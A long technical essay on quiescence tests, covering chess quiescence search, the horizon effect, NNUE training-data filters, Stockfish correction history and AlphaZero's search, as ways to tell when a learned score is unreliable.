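# Quiescence tests for learned value estimates: detecting when a score is unreliable and getting an agent to defer

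## Value estimates, search and the idea of a quiet position

A quiescence test checks whether a numerical estimate has settled enough to act on. The idea comes from computer chess, where a program gives each position a score. That score can be badly off in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so programmers trust it only in quiet positions, where no immediate forcing move, such as a capture or a check, would greatly change it. In other positions, the program searches further before using a score. Many other AI systems also act on scores, most of which now come from neural networks that learned them from data, and these scores are also unreliable in some situations. If unreliable scores tended to fluctuate, an agent could detect them before acting and either compute for longer or pass the decision to a better judge.

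### Scoring a position and searching ahead

The chess program's score is a static evaluation, a number it assigns to a position without looking at the moves that could follow. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the traditional form for a position s as a weighted sum, h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s). Each f measures one feature, such as the mobility of the pieces or the safety of the king, and each c is its weight. Material, the count of pieces left on the board, dominates the score. On the usual scale a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

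Programs need such a number because they cannot play every line out to the end. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions. A program therefore looks ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one side), scores the positions where it stops, and uses a rule called minimax to work back from those scores to a value for the current position. It takes the highest available score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. In Plaat's example, the program has three moves, each with three replies. The final positions score 6, 1 and 2 after the first move, 3, 4 and 2 after the second, and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. The opponent's best replies would leave the program with 1, 2 and 1 respectively, so the program plays the second move and values its position at 2.

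As Plaat points out, the repeated maximising in minimax tends to make errors in the scores at the bottom worse rather than average them out. Suppose that the reply with the score of 2 traps the program's queen, so that the opponent can take it whatever the program plays next. The program still chooses the line leading to that position, because the capture lies two plies beyond the point where it stopped searching.

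Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and traced it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rule for stopping the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a simple example. A program that searches one ply and counts material will take a rook with its queen if the capture leaves the count level, even though the other side then takes the queen. Berliner observed that such a program's choice depends only on what its evaluation can detect when it scores the position.

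The horizon effect does more damage when the program can delay a loss beyond its search depth. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1997), a set of lecture notes by David Eppstein, describes a program that searches seven plies and will lose a trapped knight within them. If it gives up a pawn elsewhere, the knight's capture moves beyond the seventh ply, and the search counts only the lost pawn. One move later the capture is within range again, so the program gives up another pawn, and eventually it loses the knight too. Berliner called this kind of delay the negative horizon effect, and had watched programs repeat it for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position had become hopeless.

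He also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program plays for an illusory gain. In one of his positions, White would benefit from a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away at once. A program that searches five plies chooses a line that trades pawns, then rooks, and moves the knight only on the fifth and last ply, so the search does not include Black's reply. A check for captures alone treats the final position as quiet because no capture would change the material balance. The program therefore starts the pawn exchange and gains nothing from it.

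A deeper search moves the horizon but doesn't remove it. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program searched each new best line two plies further to see whether its advantage held up. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but Berliner noted that it misses those that take two or more. It is better to choose where to stop the search based on the position. Chess engines do this with quiescence search, an extra search that follows forcing moves until it reaches quiet positions. Berliner went further and held that every quantity in the evaluation had to be quiet. The central knight shows why, since it was still unsettled after the material had settled.

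### Value functions and reward models

A value function is a learned static evaluation that predicts the future reward, or the chance of winning, from a given state. The prediction depends on how the agent goes on to behave, that is, on its policy. In the standard definition, the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may come next:

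V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

Here P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and γ discounts later rewards. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After the agent acts, temporal-difference learning, a common training method, moves V(s) a small step towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.

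A perfect value function would make search unnecessary, because its estimate would already account for a queen about to be captured. In practice, value functions are approximations. The network is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible states and must generalise to the rest, and nothing guarantees that it does so equally well everywhere.

A reward model is a network that people train on human or machine judgements to score an AI system's outputs. For language models, the training data usually consists of comparisons in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If answer i scores 2 points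 higher, the formula gives a probability of about 88 per cent. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities, so a single score has no fixed meaning on its own. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, using the reward model as a proxy for what people want.

A value function predicts the final outcome from a point partway through, while a reward model scores a finished piece of work. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested an ordinary reward model built on Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on both complete and partial answers. It picked the better of two complete answers 90.3 per cent of the time, but when it had only the first half of each answer, its accuracy was 52.0 per cent, barely above chance. Nikulkov then added training terms that pull the score at every point towards the final score, which is in effect how one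 trains a value function. Accuracy on the half answers rose to 74.3 per cent, and accuracy on complete answers did not change.

This matters for any test of volatility. An ordinary reward model's score jumps around in the middle of an answer because nobody trained the model to score partial answers, so the jumps are not evidence that the answer is bad. Errors are also harder to detect in judging essays than in forecasting chess games, because a forecast can eventually be checked against the game's result, while a judgment of an essay may only ever be checked against another judgment.

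### Volatility is not the same as error

Volatility is how much an estimate changes with further search, resampling or a slightly different input. Unreliability is how far the estimate is from the truth. A quiescence test measures volatility as a proxy for unreliability, but an estimate can be stable and wrong, or volatile and close to the truth.

When a queen is about to be captured, a level material count is volatile and wrong, because one more ply changes it by nine points. In backgammon, which has dice, an estimate can be volatile but right on average. Woolsey (2003), in *Volatility*, gives a position on the last roll of a game in which 19 of the 36 possible rolls win for the player about to throw. The correct estimate is 52.8 per cent, and after the roll it will be either 100 or 0. Bower (1998), in *Volatility*, explains how the backgammon program Jellyfish measured this volatility.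 It calculated the expected winnings after each of the 36 rolls and took their standard deviation. For Woolsey's position, with a win at +1 and a loss at −1, the formula gives 1.01, which is about as high as it can go even though the estimate is correct.

In another of Woolsey's positions, the estimate is stable and right. When a computer plays the position out many times, one side wins 77.5 per cent of the games, and no roll on the next turn will change its chances noticeably.

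The troublesome case is a stable error, an estimate that is stable but wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, produced one with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task so that their disagreement can be used to measure doubt. The networks had to fit a curve that oscillates sharply on its left side, where the data contained almost no noise. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, made all the networks miss the oscillations, so their predictions were clearly wrong while their disagreement stayed low. The same combination occurs in real play, in a Go program of superhuman strength and in the chess positions known as fortresses.

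Volatility works well as a sign of an unreliable score in chess because the game involves no chance. If both sides play perfectly, the true value of a position stays the same from move to move, so a perfect score would never change under deeper search. A large change between a shallower and a deeper search therefore proves that at least one of the two scores was wrong. Some change is routine, though. Plaat describes how scores swing between odd and even search depths because having the move is usually an advantage.

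In a dice game, the true value changes with every roll, though the changes average zero. Volatility can even be a reason to act at once. A backgammon player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game. Woolsey holds that doubling is right in the 52.8 per cent position, because the player will have no later chance, and wrong in the 77.5 per cent position, because the player loses nothing by waiting a turn. Gerald Tesauro built this into TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a learned value function. In the discussion that Bower started, Tesauro explained that the program doubled when its expected winnings passed a threshold, which in theory was 0.6 of the stake at zero volatility and 0 at maximum volatility.

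To detect when its estimate is unreliable, an agent therefore has to separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much the system learns. With an ensemble, the usual method splits the total variance of the prediction into two parts. It treats the average noise that the individual networks predict as aleatoric and the variance between their predictions as epistemic.

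Jiménez and colleagues object that this split leaves out bias, the error that all the networks share, because a shared error adds nothing to the variance between them. Worse, the shared error gets counted in the other term, so on the left side of their curve the ensemble reported a good deal of chance where there was almost none. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting epistemic uncertainty directly, defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected error beyond what chance makes unavoidable. It warns against relying on disagreement when the true function lies outside what the model can represent. Excess risk is a better definition of what one wants to know, but it is harder to measure because it requires some access to the truth.

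### Four premises

Once a test has flagged an estimate, the system can respond by extension or deferral. Extension means doing more computation on the state before trusting its score, as a chess engine does when it plays out the captures. This takes computing time and can only uncover what the system's own search can reach. Deferral means handing the decision to another judge, such as a person, a mentor policy (a second agent that already plays well) or a stronger model. It takes up the judge's time and helps only if that judge does better on the states in question. Neither response helps when the uncertainty comes from chance, since even the best player in the world would put the last-roll position at 52.8 per cent.

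The proposal to carry the quiescence test over from chess to learned estimates rests on four premises.

1. The estimate has a reliable region, a set of states on which it is close enough to the truth to act on.
2. Leaving that region shows up as volatility.
3. The system can measure the volatility before it acts.
4. Something better than the estimate is available, either more search or another judge.

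Premise 1 is a weak assumption, since an estimate with no such region would be useless. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Every stable error is a counterexample to that premise, so its strength depends on how common such errors are and whether an adversary can seek them out.

Premise 3 is partly about computing time, because a test that takes as long as a full search saves nothing. The UC Irvine notes suggest a possible quick test for hand-written evaluations, which is to add up the absolute values of the terms in the score. A position with large advantages on both sides then counts as complicated even when they cancel out. Premise 4 is easy to satisfy in chess, where the program can use the rules to work out exactly what each move leads to. An agent that is about to send an email or delete a file has no such simulator and has to rely on a person or another model.

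We check these premises against ten cases, from capture search in chess to language-model agents that ask for help. For each case, we describe what the test takes as input, what triggers it, what the system then does, and which errors the test misses.

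## Chess engines: searching captures until the position is quiet

The rule that a program should score only quiet positions is older than any working chess program. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed an evaluation much like the weighted sum above, but said it applies only in "relatively quiescent positions". In his example of a queen exchange, White takes Black's queen and is a queen ahead only until Black takes back. Shannon considered adding terms to the formula for exchanges in progress, but thought it better for the program to play out the moves.

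He also sketched a test, a function g(P) that equals 1 if any piece in position P is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it, or if certain checks are possible, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each line of play until g(P) reached 0, always going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne had a similar idea in 1948, when they wrote instructions for a chess program that no existing machine could run. The version published in *Faster Than Thought* (Turing, 1953) examines every White move and every Black reply, then follows only "considerable" moves, which are recaptures, captures of undefended pieces, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. Turing called a position with no considerable moves dead, and the program scores it by counting material. In any other position,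 the side to move can either make its best considerable move or accept the material count as it stands. Chess engines still give the side to move this choice.

Whether a position counts as quiet depends partly on how much time the program has. A speaker in the 1950 *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* suggested a threshold, τ, for how forceful a move must be before the program examines it. A position with no move above the threshold would count as quiescent. The threshold would rise when the machine was short of time or as the search went deeper.

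Christopher Strachey used a simpler rule in his draughts program, which *Faster Than Thought* also describes. An earlier version searched to a fixed depth and gave away one man after another to delay the opponent getting a king, an example of the horizon effect. Strachey changed it to continue each line until it found two consecutive moves without a capture. He still had to limit the depth to save time, and within that limit the program scored losing two men the same as letting the opponent get a king. He fixed this by lowering the value of a king from 3 men to 2½.

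### The algorithm line by line

The short outline below shows the modern version of quiescence search. Every score is from the point of view of the side to move, so it changes sign whenever the turn passes.

```
quiesce(position, alpha, beta):
    best = evaluate(position)
    if best >= beta: return best
    if best > alpha: alpha = best
    for each capture:
        score = -quiesce(position after capture, -beta, -alpha)
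        if score > best: best = score
        if score >= beta: return best
        if score > alpha: alpha = score
    return best
```

The main search calls this function wherever it reaches its depth limit. Alpha is the score the side to move can already get elsewhere in the search. Beta is the score the opponent can already hold that side to elsewhere. If a position is worth beta or more to the side to move, the opponent will avoid it, so the program does not have to compute its exact value.

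The quiescence function first computes the static evaluation, which programmers call the stand-pat score. The search treats this score as a lower bound on the position's value, assuming that the side to move has some quiet move that leaves it no worse off. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) gives an example where White's only capture is a knight taking a pawn, after which a bishop takes the knight. Without the stand-pat score, the search would have to capture and would score the position at −2, although White can leave the pawn alone.

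The stand-pat score assumes that the side to move can deal with any threats against it. A beginner on a programmers' forum objected that the score must be wrong if White is a queen ahead but about to lose the queen. H. G. Muller replied, in *Cutoffs in Quiescence Search*, that it is White's turn, so White can save the queen before Black can capture it.

If the stand-pat score reaches beta, the function returns without trying any captures. If the score lies between alpha and beta, it becomes the new alpha, and a capture must beat it to change the result. The function then tries each capture in turn, calling itself for the opponent with the bounds swapped and negated. It returns the better of the stand-pat score and the best capture score.

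The search has to end because every capture removes a piece. A game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so no sequence of captures can be longer than 30 plies. Most are much shorter, because one side soon does better by standing pat.

Suppose that material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that a black piece defends. White also has a quiet move that changes nothing. A program that searches one ply and counts material gives the capture +1 and the quiet move 0, so it takes the pawn. With quiescence search, the program examines these positions:

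| Position | Side to move | Alpha and beta | Stand-pat score | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After White's quiet move | Black | −∞, +∞ | 0 | 0 |
| After the queen takes the pawn | Black | −∞, 0 | −1 | +8 |
| After Black takes the queen | White | 0, +1 | −8 | −8 |

The main search tries the quiet move first. Black has nothing to capture and stands pat at 0, so White can count on at least 0. If the queen takes the pawn instead, standing pat would give Black −1, so Black tries the recapture. White has then won a pawn and lost a queen, for a score of 1 − 9 = −8, and has no further captures. From Black's side this is +8, which is above beta, so the function stops looking at other captures. The main search compares −8 for taking the pawn with 0 for the quiet move and chooses the quiet move. If the pawn had been undefended, Black would have had to stand pat at −1, and White would have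 taken the pawn for a gain of 1.

### Which moves to search

A search limited to captures misses other forcing moves. Engines usually include promotions, because turning a pawn into a queen changes the material count by eight points. Checks are harder because they need not capture anything, so a sequence of them can go on indefinitely. Beal describes a typical compromise from the 1970s program Chess 4.5, which searched captures and checks on the first ply and only captures after that.

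Even a search limited to captures can be very large. In *Accuracy and Savings in Depth-Limited Capture Search*, Bettadapur and Marsland (1988) estimated that a position with six possible captures, and fewer at each later level, leads to about 500,000 positions if the program cannot cut any of them off. The main search may reach thousands of such positions. In the forum thread *Quiescence Search Explosions*, Duran (2022) describes another engine's fix, which is to stop searching beyond a certain depth, unless a king is in check, and add an estimate of the current exchange to the static evaluation.

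That estimate comes from static exchange evaluation, which calculates the result of a series of captures on one square without playing them. Each side captures with its least valuable piece first and may stop when capturing again would lose material. If a rook takes a knight that a pawn defends, the result is 3 − 5 = −2. Engines use the calculation to discard losing captures, such as the queen's capture in the example above.

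Static exchange evaluation considers only one square, so it can miss effects elsewhere. Bettadapur and Marsland give the example of a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. The pinned piece may appear to defend a square when it cannot recapture there, and a program may detect this only by playing the capture.

Delta pruning skips captures that are too small to matter. The program adds the value of the captured piece and a safety margin to the stand-pat score, and skips the capture if the total is still below alpha. Suppose the side to move can get a level position elsewhere, so alpha is 0, but is six points behind in this one. Winning a pawn would raise its score to −5, and a two-point margin would raise that to −3. This is still below alpha, so the program skips the capture.

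*Quiescent Search* (2026), a guide to the relevant code in the open-source engine Stockfish, describes a similar check called futility pruning and a second check based on static exchange evaluation. The function returns the stand-pat score if every capture fails these checks or if there are no captures, so the rest of the program cannot use the score to distinguish a quiet position from one whose captures were skipped.

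Bettadapur and Marsland measured how often stopping a capture search early changes its result. They took about 80,000 unquiet positions from searches of two sets of test positions and ran capture searches on each, with depth limits from 2 to 10 plies. They counted an error whenever the result differed from that of a 16-ply capture search. The error rate was as high as 5.5 per cent at 4 plies. At 7 plies it was about 0.5 per cent, and the search examined 15 to 20 per cent fewer positions than the 16-ply search. The error rate became negligible only at 9 plies or more.

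Odd depth limits did better than even ones because the side that makes the first capture also makes the last. Bettadapur and Marsland concluded that programs should avoid a depth limit if possible, since even a very shallow one saved only about half the work.

These figures compare one capture search with another, and the 16-ply search can also be wrong. If a winning move is not a capture, both searches miss it and the comparison shows no error. The 0.5 per cent therefore includes only the errors caused by stopping at 7 plies, not those caused by ignoring quiet moves.

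### Passing instead of looking for captures

Beal found a way to run quiescence search without defining captures for the program. He used the null move, in which a player passes. Chess does not allow passing, but a program can calculate the result. A player nearly always has a better move than passing, so the score after a pass is a lower bound on the position's value to that player. The stand-pat score is the simplest case, because passing leaves the material count unchanged.

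The program takes the score after a pass as a lower bound and then tries every legal move, not only captures. The opponent may also pass after each move, which gives an upper bound on how much the move can gain. The search stops when the two bounds meet.

Suppose material is level, so White gets 0 by passing. If White moves a pawn forward without capturing, Black can pass and keep the score at 0. White has gained nothing over passing, so the program drops the line. If White takes a pawn, a pass leaves Black at −1, so the program searches Black's other moves for something better. The program searches captures more deeply only because they change the score. With a material count as the evaluation, it searches the same lines as an ordinary capture search, plus one extra ply for each quiet move it rejects.

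The procedure works with any evaluation function, so Beal ran it a second time, using the result of a capture search as the score for each position. An attack on the queen now counts as unquiet, because a capture search shows the queen being lost if its owner passes. This second level picked out checks, escapes from check, attacks, defences and blocks, although the only chess knowledge programmed in was how to count material. On average, it searched about four of the roughly 35 legal moves in each position.

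Beal tested it on 300 tactical puzzles from a 1945 book by Fred Reinfeld, after adding a check for checkmate to the capture search. The program solved 276. Belle, a special-purpose chess computer, had solved 273 with a limit of three minutes per puzzle. Belle examined about 100 times as many positions per second, so Beal divided his program's times by 100. After that adjustment, his program could match Belle's score in 12 seconds per puzzle, one fifteenth of Belle's limit. Twelve of the 276 puzzles counted as solved because the program found a flaw in Reinfeld's answer.

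The result is good evidence that a test based on changes in the score can find tactics with little computation. But every puzzle in the book contains a tactic, so the experiment did not measure how often the program wrongly treats ordinary positions as quiet. Beal remarked that good results on tactical problems are relatively easy to get.

Beal also wrote a version with a depth limit that returns three numbers. Two are the bounds from null moves, which he treats as reliable, and the third is an ordinary estimate somewhere between them. In one of his examples, the first move is worth between 0 and 1 and the other two are worth at most 0, so the program can choose the first move without knowing its exact value. In another, one move is worth exactly 0 and another could be worth from −2 to 3, so the choice depends on the second move's true value. An ordinary quiescence search returns a single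 number, which doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The method depends on an evaluation that changes in large steps, such as a material count. With a finer scale, almost every move shifts the score slightly, so the bounds rarely meet and the search becomes too large. Beal expected most game programs to need a depth limit for this reason. Neural networks also produce finely graded scores, so a test for learned estimates would need to ignore changes below some threshold.

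### Checking how much depends on one move

The search can also reveal that a score is unreliable. Beal calls a position stable if several moves lead to the best score, because an error in one move's score would not change the result. Suppose two positions both score 0. In the first, five moves score 0. In the second, one move scores 0 and the rest score −5. If the search has misjudged that one move, the true value of the second position could be five points lower.

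Singular extensions, which Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu published in 1990, are a method for finding positions of the second kind. The program searches the alternatives to a promising move, and if they are all worse by a set margin, it searches that move more deeply. The move does not have to be a capture or a check. Beal notes that a full-depth search for such moves would take too much computation, but that a shallower search was enough to help.

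David McAllester's conspiracy numbers count how many of the scores at the leaves of the whole search tree would have to change to alter the result. This is close to a direct measure of volatility, but Beal reports that the method was not effective enough to become widespread. He judged null moves the most efficient way to detect instability in practice.

### Errors that the test misses

A game from 1952 shows how a capture search can fail. Turing worked through his rules by hand, playing White against a colleague, Alick Glennie. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives the moves. On move 29, with material level, White's queen took a pawn, and Black moved a rook to attack the queen along a file. White's king stood behind the queen on the same file, so the queen could not leave it, and White resigned.

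The rook move captured nothing and left White with no considerable move. Under Turing's published rules, the position is therefore dead and White counts as a pawn ahead. The assumption behind the stand-pat score, that the side to move can deal with any threats, was false here. The software company ChessBase later programmed the rules with a full three-ply search before the captures, and its version chose a different move.

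Friedel and Kasparov also found moves where Turing seems not to have followed the captures to the end. On move 5 he chose a bishop move that loses a pawn in a short series of exchanges. If he had chosen a different bishop move, Black would have lost a queen in the same exchanges.

Turing admitted that his machine was "quite defenceless against forks", in which one piece attacks two others at once. The side to move can usually save only one of them, but the stand-pat score counts both as safe. Some engines subtract a penalty when several pieces are under attack, for instance half the value of the piece the player will probably lose.

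Zugzwang is a position in which every legal move makes things worse, so the player would be better off passing. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, and Black has only a king, on e8. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to f7. White's king then moves to d7, the pawn promotes next turn, and White wins. If Black could pass, White would have to either abandon the pawn or leave Black with no legal move, and either would be a draw. A capture search finds no captures and returns −1 for Black, although the position is lost. The null move also fails in zugzwang, because it assumes that the player has a move at least as good as passing.

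Beal considers such positions negligibly rare in practice, and they occur mainly late in the game. Many engines stop using null moves when the side to move has only a king and pawns. They also remove the option to stand pat when the player is in check, since the player has to respond.

Quiet moves that threaten mate are more common in the middle of a game. Suppose material is level, Black's king is on its back row behind three unmoved pawns, and White moves a rook to an open file, threatening mate on that row. The rook move is not a capture or a check. If Black can make room for the king by moving a pawn, a level score is about right. If Black has no defence, White is winning and the score should show that. A capture search returns the same level score in both cases. It can also miss the mate on the next move, because the rook gives mate without capturing anything.

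Searching checks on the first ply would catch that last error, but engine developers do not always consider it worth the time. In a 2025 copy of Stockfish's source code, the quiescence search first tries a move stored from an earlier search of the same position, then the captures. It has separate stages for escaping check but none for giving check without a capture.

Stockfish relies on its main search to find the remaining threats. The main search examines quiet moves, and the engine repeats it with a larger depth limit for as long as it has time. A later search will usually reach a mate that lies just beyond an earlier one. Searching deeper does not help in a fortress, where it can keep returning the same wrong score.

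## Stockfish-style networks: training only on quiet positions

Developers can use quiescence search to control which positions an engine scores, and they can also choose which positions its evaluation learns from. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative to the engine's hand-written evaluation formula, and they removed the formula in Stockfish 16.1. Developers commonly train such networks only on quiet positions. This determines in advance which positions the network can score reliably and leaves the search to handle the others.

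### A network small enough for a fast search

The design is called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts about where the pieces stand. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) gives the example of a black king on g8 together with a queen on d8.

Each fact that is true adds its own set of weights to a running total. The archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* describes a version in which this total is 256 numbers for each king. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for the new one. Only a king move requires more work. Three much smaller layers then turn the totals into a score.

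The network still halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Its scores were good enough to make up for that. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. That is a gain of 93 Elo points, and a 100-point advantage predicts winning about 64 per cent of the points available.

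The developers trained the network to predict the scores that a moderate-depth search gave millions of positions, so its static evaluation includes some of what a search would find. But in the middle of an exchange, the searched score may depend on whether one particular piece can recapture. A small network has trouble learning such details, and learning them matters less because the quiescence search will play out the captures anyway.

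### A filter for Chinese chess

Tan and Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, give a complete recipe for choosing the positions. They worked on xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and started from 44,000 tournament games and 30,000 games between engines. From each position in these games they played every legal move, then tested the position that resulted. They dropped it if any of these conditions held:

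1. The side to move was in check.
2. The static and quiescence scores differed by more than 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).
3. The static score and the score from an ordinary full search differed by more than 70 centipawns.

Here are three invented positions, with scores in centipawns from the point of view of the side to move, which is not in check:

| Position | Static | Quiescence | Full search | Result |
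|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight can take an undefended rook | 0 | +500 | +500 | Dropped, because 500 is more than 60 |
| A knight can attack the king and a rook at once | +20 | +20 | +480 | Dropped, because 460 is more than 70 |
| The only captures are even trades | +30 | +45 | +70 | Kept, with differences of 15 and 40 |

The second position shows why the filter needs a full search. The knight's move is not a capture, so the quiescence search stops at the static score. The same happens when the side to move is about to lose a piece, because it can stand pat. The 60-centipawn margin can therefore detect only gains for the side to move.

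A position can also pass all three tests with a wrong score, for instance if it contains a quiet mating attack too deep for the full search to find. Conversely, the filter drops some calm positions that the network could have learned from, such as one that the hand-written evaluation misjudges and the full search corrects by 80 centipawns.

Tan and Medina report that training on volatile positions sometimes did not converge. When it did converge, it took longer and ended with much larger errors, and the resulting engine might give up pieces for nothing or miscount material. They give no figures for these effects or for the other margins they tried before settling on 60 and 70.

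Their data still had to vary in other ways. They recommend that one side be ahead by more than a pawn in at least 40 per cent of positions. They warn that an engine trained only on level positions would throw away two rooks and still score the position as equal. Playing every legal move from each position helps produce these unbalanced positions, because many legal moves are blunders.

The engine with the trained network won 65 per cent of its games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a gain of about 100 Elo. That evaluation was very simple, a table of values for each piece on each square, and any reasonable network might have beaten it. Tan and Medina did not train the same network on unfiltered positions and play the two against each other, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the filter.

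### Stockfish's own filter

Stockfish's trainer has a simpler rule, an option called smart-fen-skipping that leaves out positions where the king is in check or the best move is a capture, according to forum user jdart in the thread *NNUE*. In another thread, *Best practices for NNUE training data generation?*, an engine developer recommends leaving out the same positions and reports that this worked well.

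Both filters drop the position with the undefended rook, but only Stockfish's rule keeps the one where a knight can fork the king and rook. It keeps that position because the best move is not a capture, so the network is trained on the searched score of +480. The rule also drops any position whose best move is an even trade, even if the trade leaves the score unchanged.

Stockfish's rule seems the better fit for an engine whose quiescence search examines captures. That search can correct the score when the best move is a capture but not when it is a quiet fork, so the network has to score positions with quiet forks correctly by itself. Tan and Medina's network is not trained on these positions but still has to score them when the search stops there.

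Stockfish also uses its network on positions that are not quiet. In the 2025 source code, the network scores nearly every position where the side to move is not in check, including those with captures still to come. The search uses these scores to decide which lines to cut short, so an overestimate in a volatile position can end the quiescence search before it tries the capture that would correct the score. When the side to move is in check, the main search reuses the score from two plies earlier.

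Newer networks have more information about volatile positions. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, added inputs for threats, which *Stockfish TI is coming* describes as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the second's square. The developers trained that version's network on over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. For Stockfish 19, also from 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. Neither version's release notes specify whether the developers still filter for quiet positions. Threat inputs might make the filter less necessary, but testing this would require comparing networks trained with and without the filter.

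### Correction history: remembering where the score was wrong

Even in a quiet position the network can be wrong, and a later search may reveal the error. Recent versions of Stockfish record these errors during play and use them to adjust other scores, a method called correction history. In *@Discord guys*, Viz (2024), who wrote Stockfish's version, credits the idea to the developer of Caissa, another engine.

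The first version grouped positions by pawn structure. If searches kept returning higher scores than the network for positions with the same pawns, the engine raised the network's score the next time those pawns appeared. The correction could not exceed 32 of the engine's internal units. Two tests with a combined 226,000 games, listed in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, showed a gain of between one and two Elo points.

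The 2025 source code also groups positions by the placement of knights and bishops, by each side's pieces other than pawns, and by recent moves. After a search, the engine computes

b = (search score − static score) × depth / 8

and limits b to between −256 and 256. Each group scales b by its own factor and updates its record by the rule

new record = old record + b − old record × |b| / 1024

The last term gradually reduces the weight of old errors and keeps every record between −1024 and 1024. The engine skips the update when the side to move is in check or the best move is a capture. The trainer's filter uses the same two exclusions, which keep the record free of errors that a capture search would fix.

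Suppose the static score is 50 units and an 8-ply search returns 90, so b is 40. If all records start at zero, a later position that shares only the pawns gets a correction of about 2 units, while one that differs only in where a black rook stands gets at least 8. One search changes the correction little, but repeated errors in the same direction can increase it to a maximum of about 312 units.

The engine also searches further when the correction is large. It normally searches moves late in its list less deeply, but a large correction in either direction shrinks that reduction by up to 1.3 plies. A large correction also widens the margin the engine requires before it abandons a line. The main question for a quiescence test is whether past errors can show where more computation is worthwhile, and here they can, though the benefit is small. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241222-1426*, tested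 the change in search depth over 109,216 games at a short time limit. The new version won 28,415 and lost 27,989, a gain of about one Elo point. It gained about two points at a longer limit.

Extra search can also weaken play. In *Dev Builds » 20250112-2036*, Viren6 (2025) used correction history to help decide when to search a move several plies deeper, and allowed larger extensions than before. The new version lost about 4 Elo points in short games, though it passed a test with very long time limits.

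Correction history misses errors that persist through the search, because the search score then matches the network's and the record stays near zero. It also misses errors in opposite directions, which cancel. If one search raises the score of a pawn structure by 40 units and the next lowers it by 40, the record returns almost to zero, and the engine treats a volatile group of positions like a reliable one. Separately recording the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, would prevent this cancellation.

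### AlphaZero: no separate quiescence search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that it has no quiescence search and none of the other special techniques of a conventional chess engine. Its network scores whatever position the search reaches, even in the middle of an exchange. The network learned to predict the final result from positions in AlphaZero's own games, so its score has to account for a possible recapture.

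The network also gives each legal move a probability, called the prior, and the search uses it to choose what to examine. This method is Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new one, scores that with the network, and adds the score to the average of each move along the way. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

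Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is its prior, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and C sets how much the search explores.

This can substitute for a quiescence search. Suppose a queen takes a defended pawn, and the network scores the position at +0.2, where +1 is a win, without accounting for the recapture. If the recapture has a high prior, the search will try it next. After nine more visits, all through the recapture and each scoring −0.8, the average for taking the pawn falls to −0.7.

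Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because many of their errors cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up the tree. But averaging can also hide a single strong reply. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player at +0.5 and one lets the opponent force a win within a few plies, which makes the move a shallow trap. Minimax scores the move at −1, but the average is +0.45 if the search has tried every reply once.

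As the search continues, it tries the winning reply more often and the average falls. How soon it first tries that reply depends on the reply's prior. For an untried reply, the second term of the formula is C × P × √N, so if the prior is ten times smaller, N must be about 100 times larger to give the same value. A trap is therefore most dangerous when the network gives the refutation a low prior. A full-width alpha-beta search would try every reply at a shallow depth, although Stockfish also prunes some of them.

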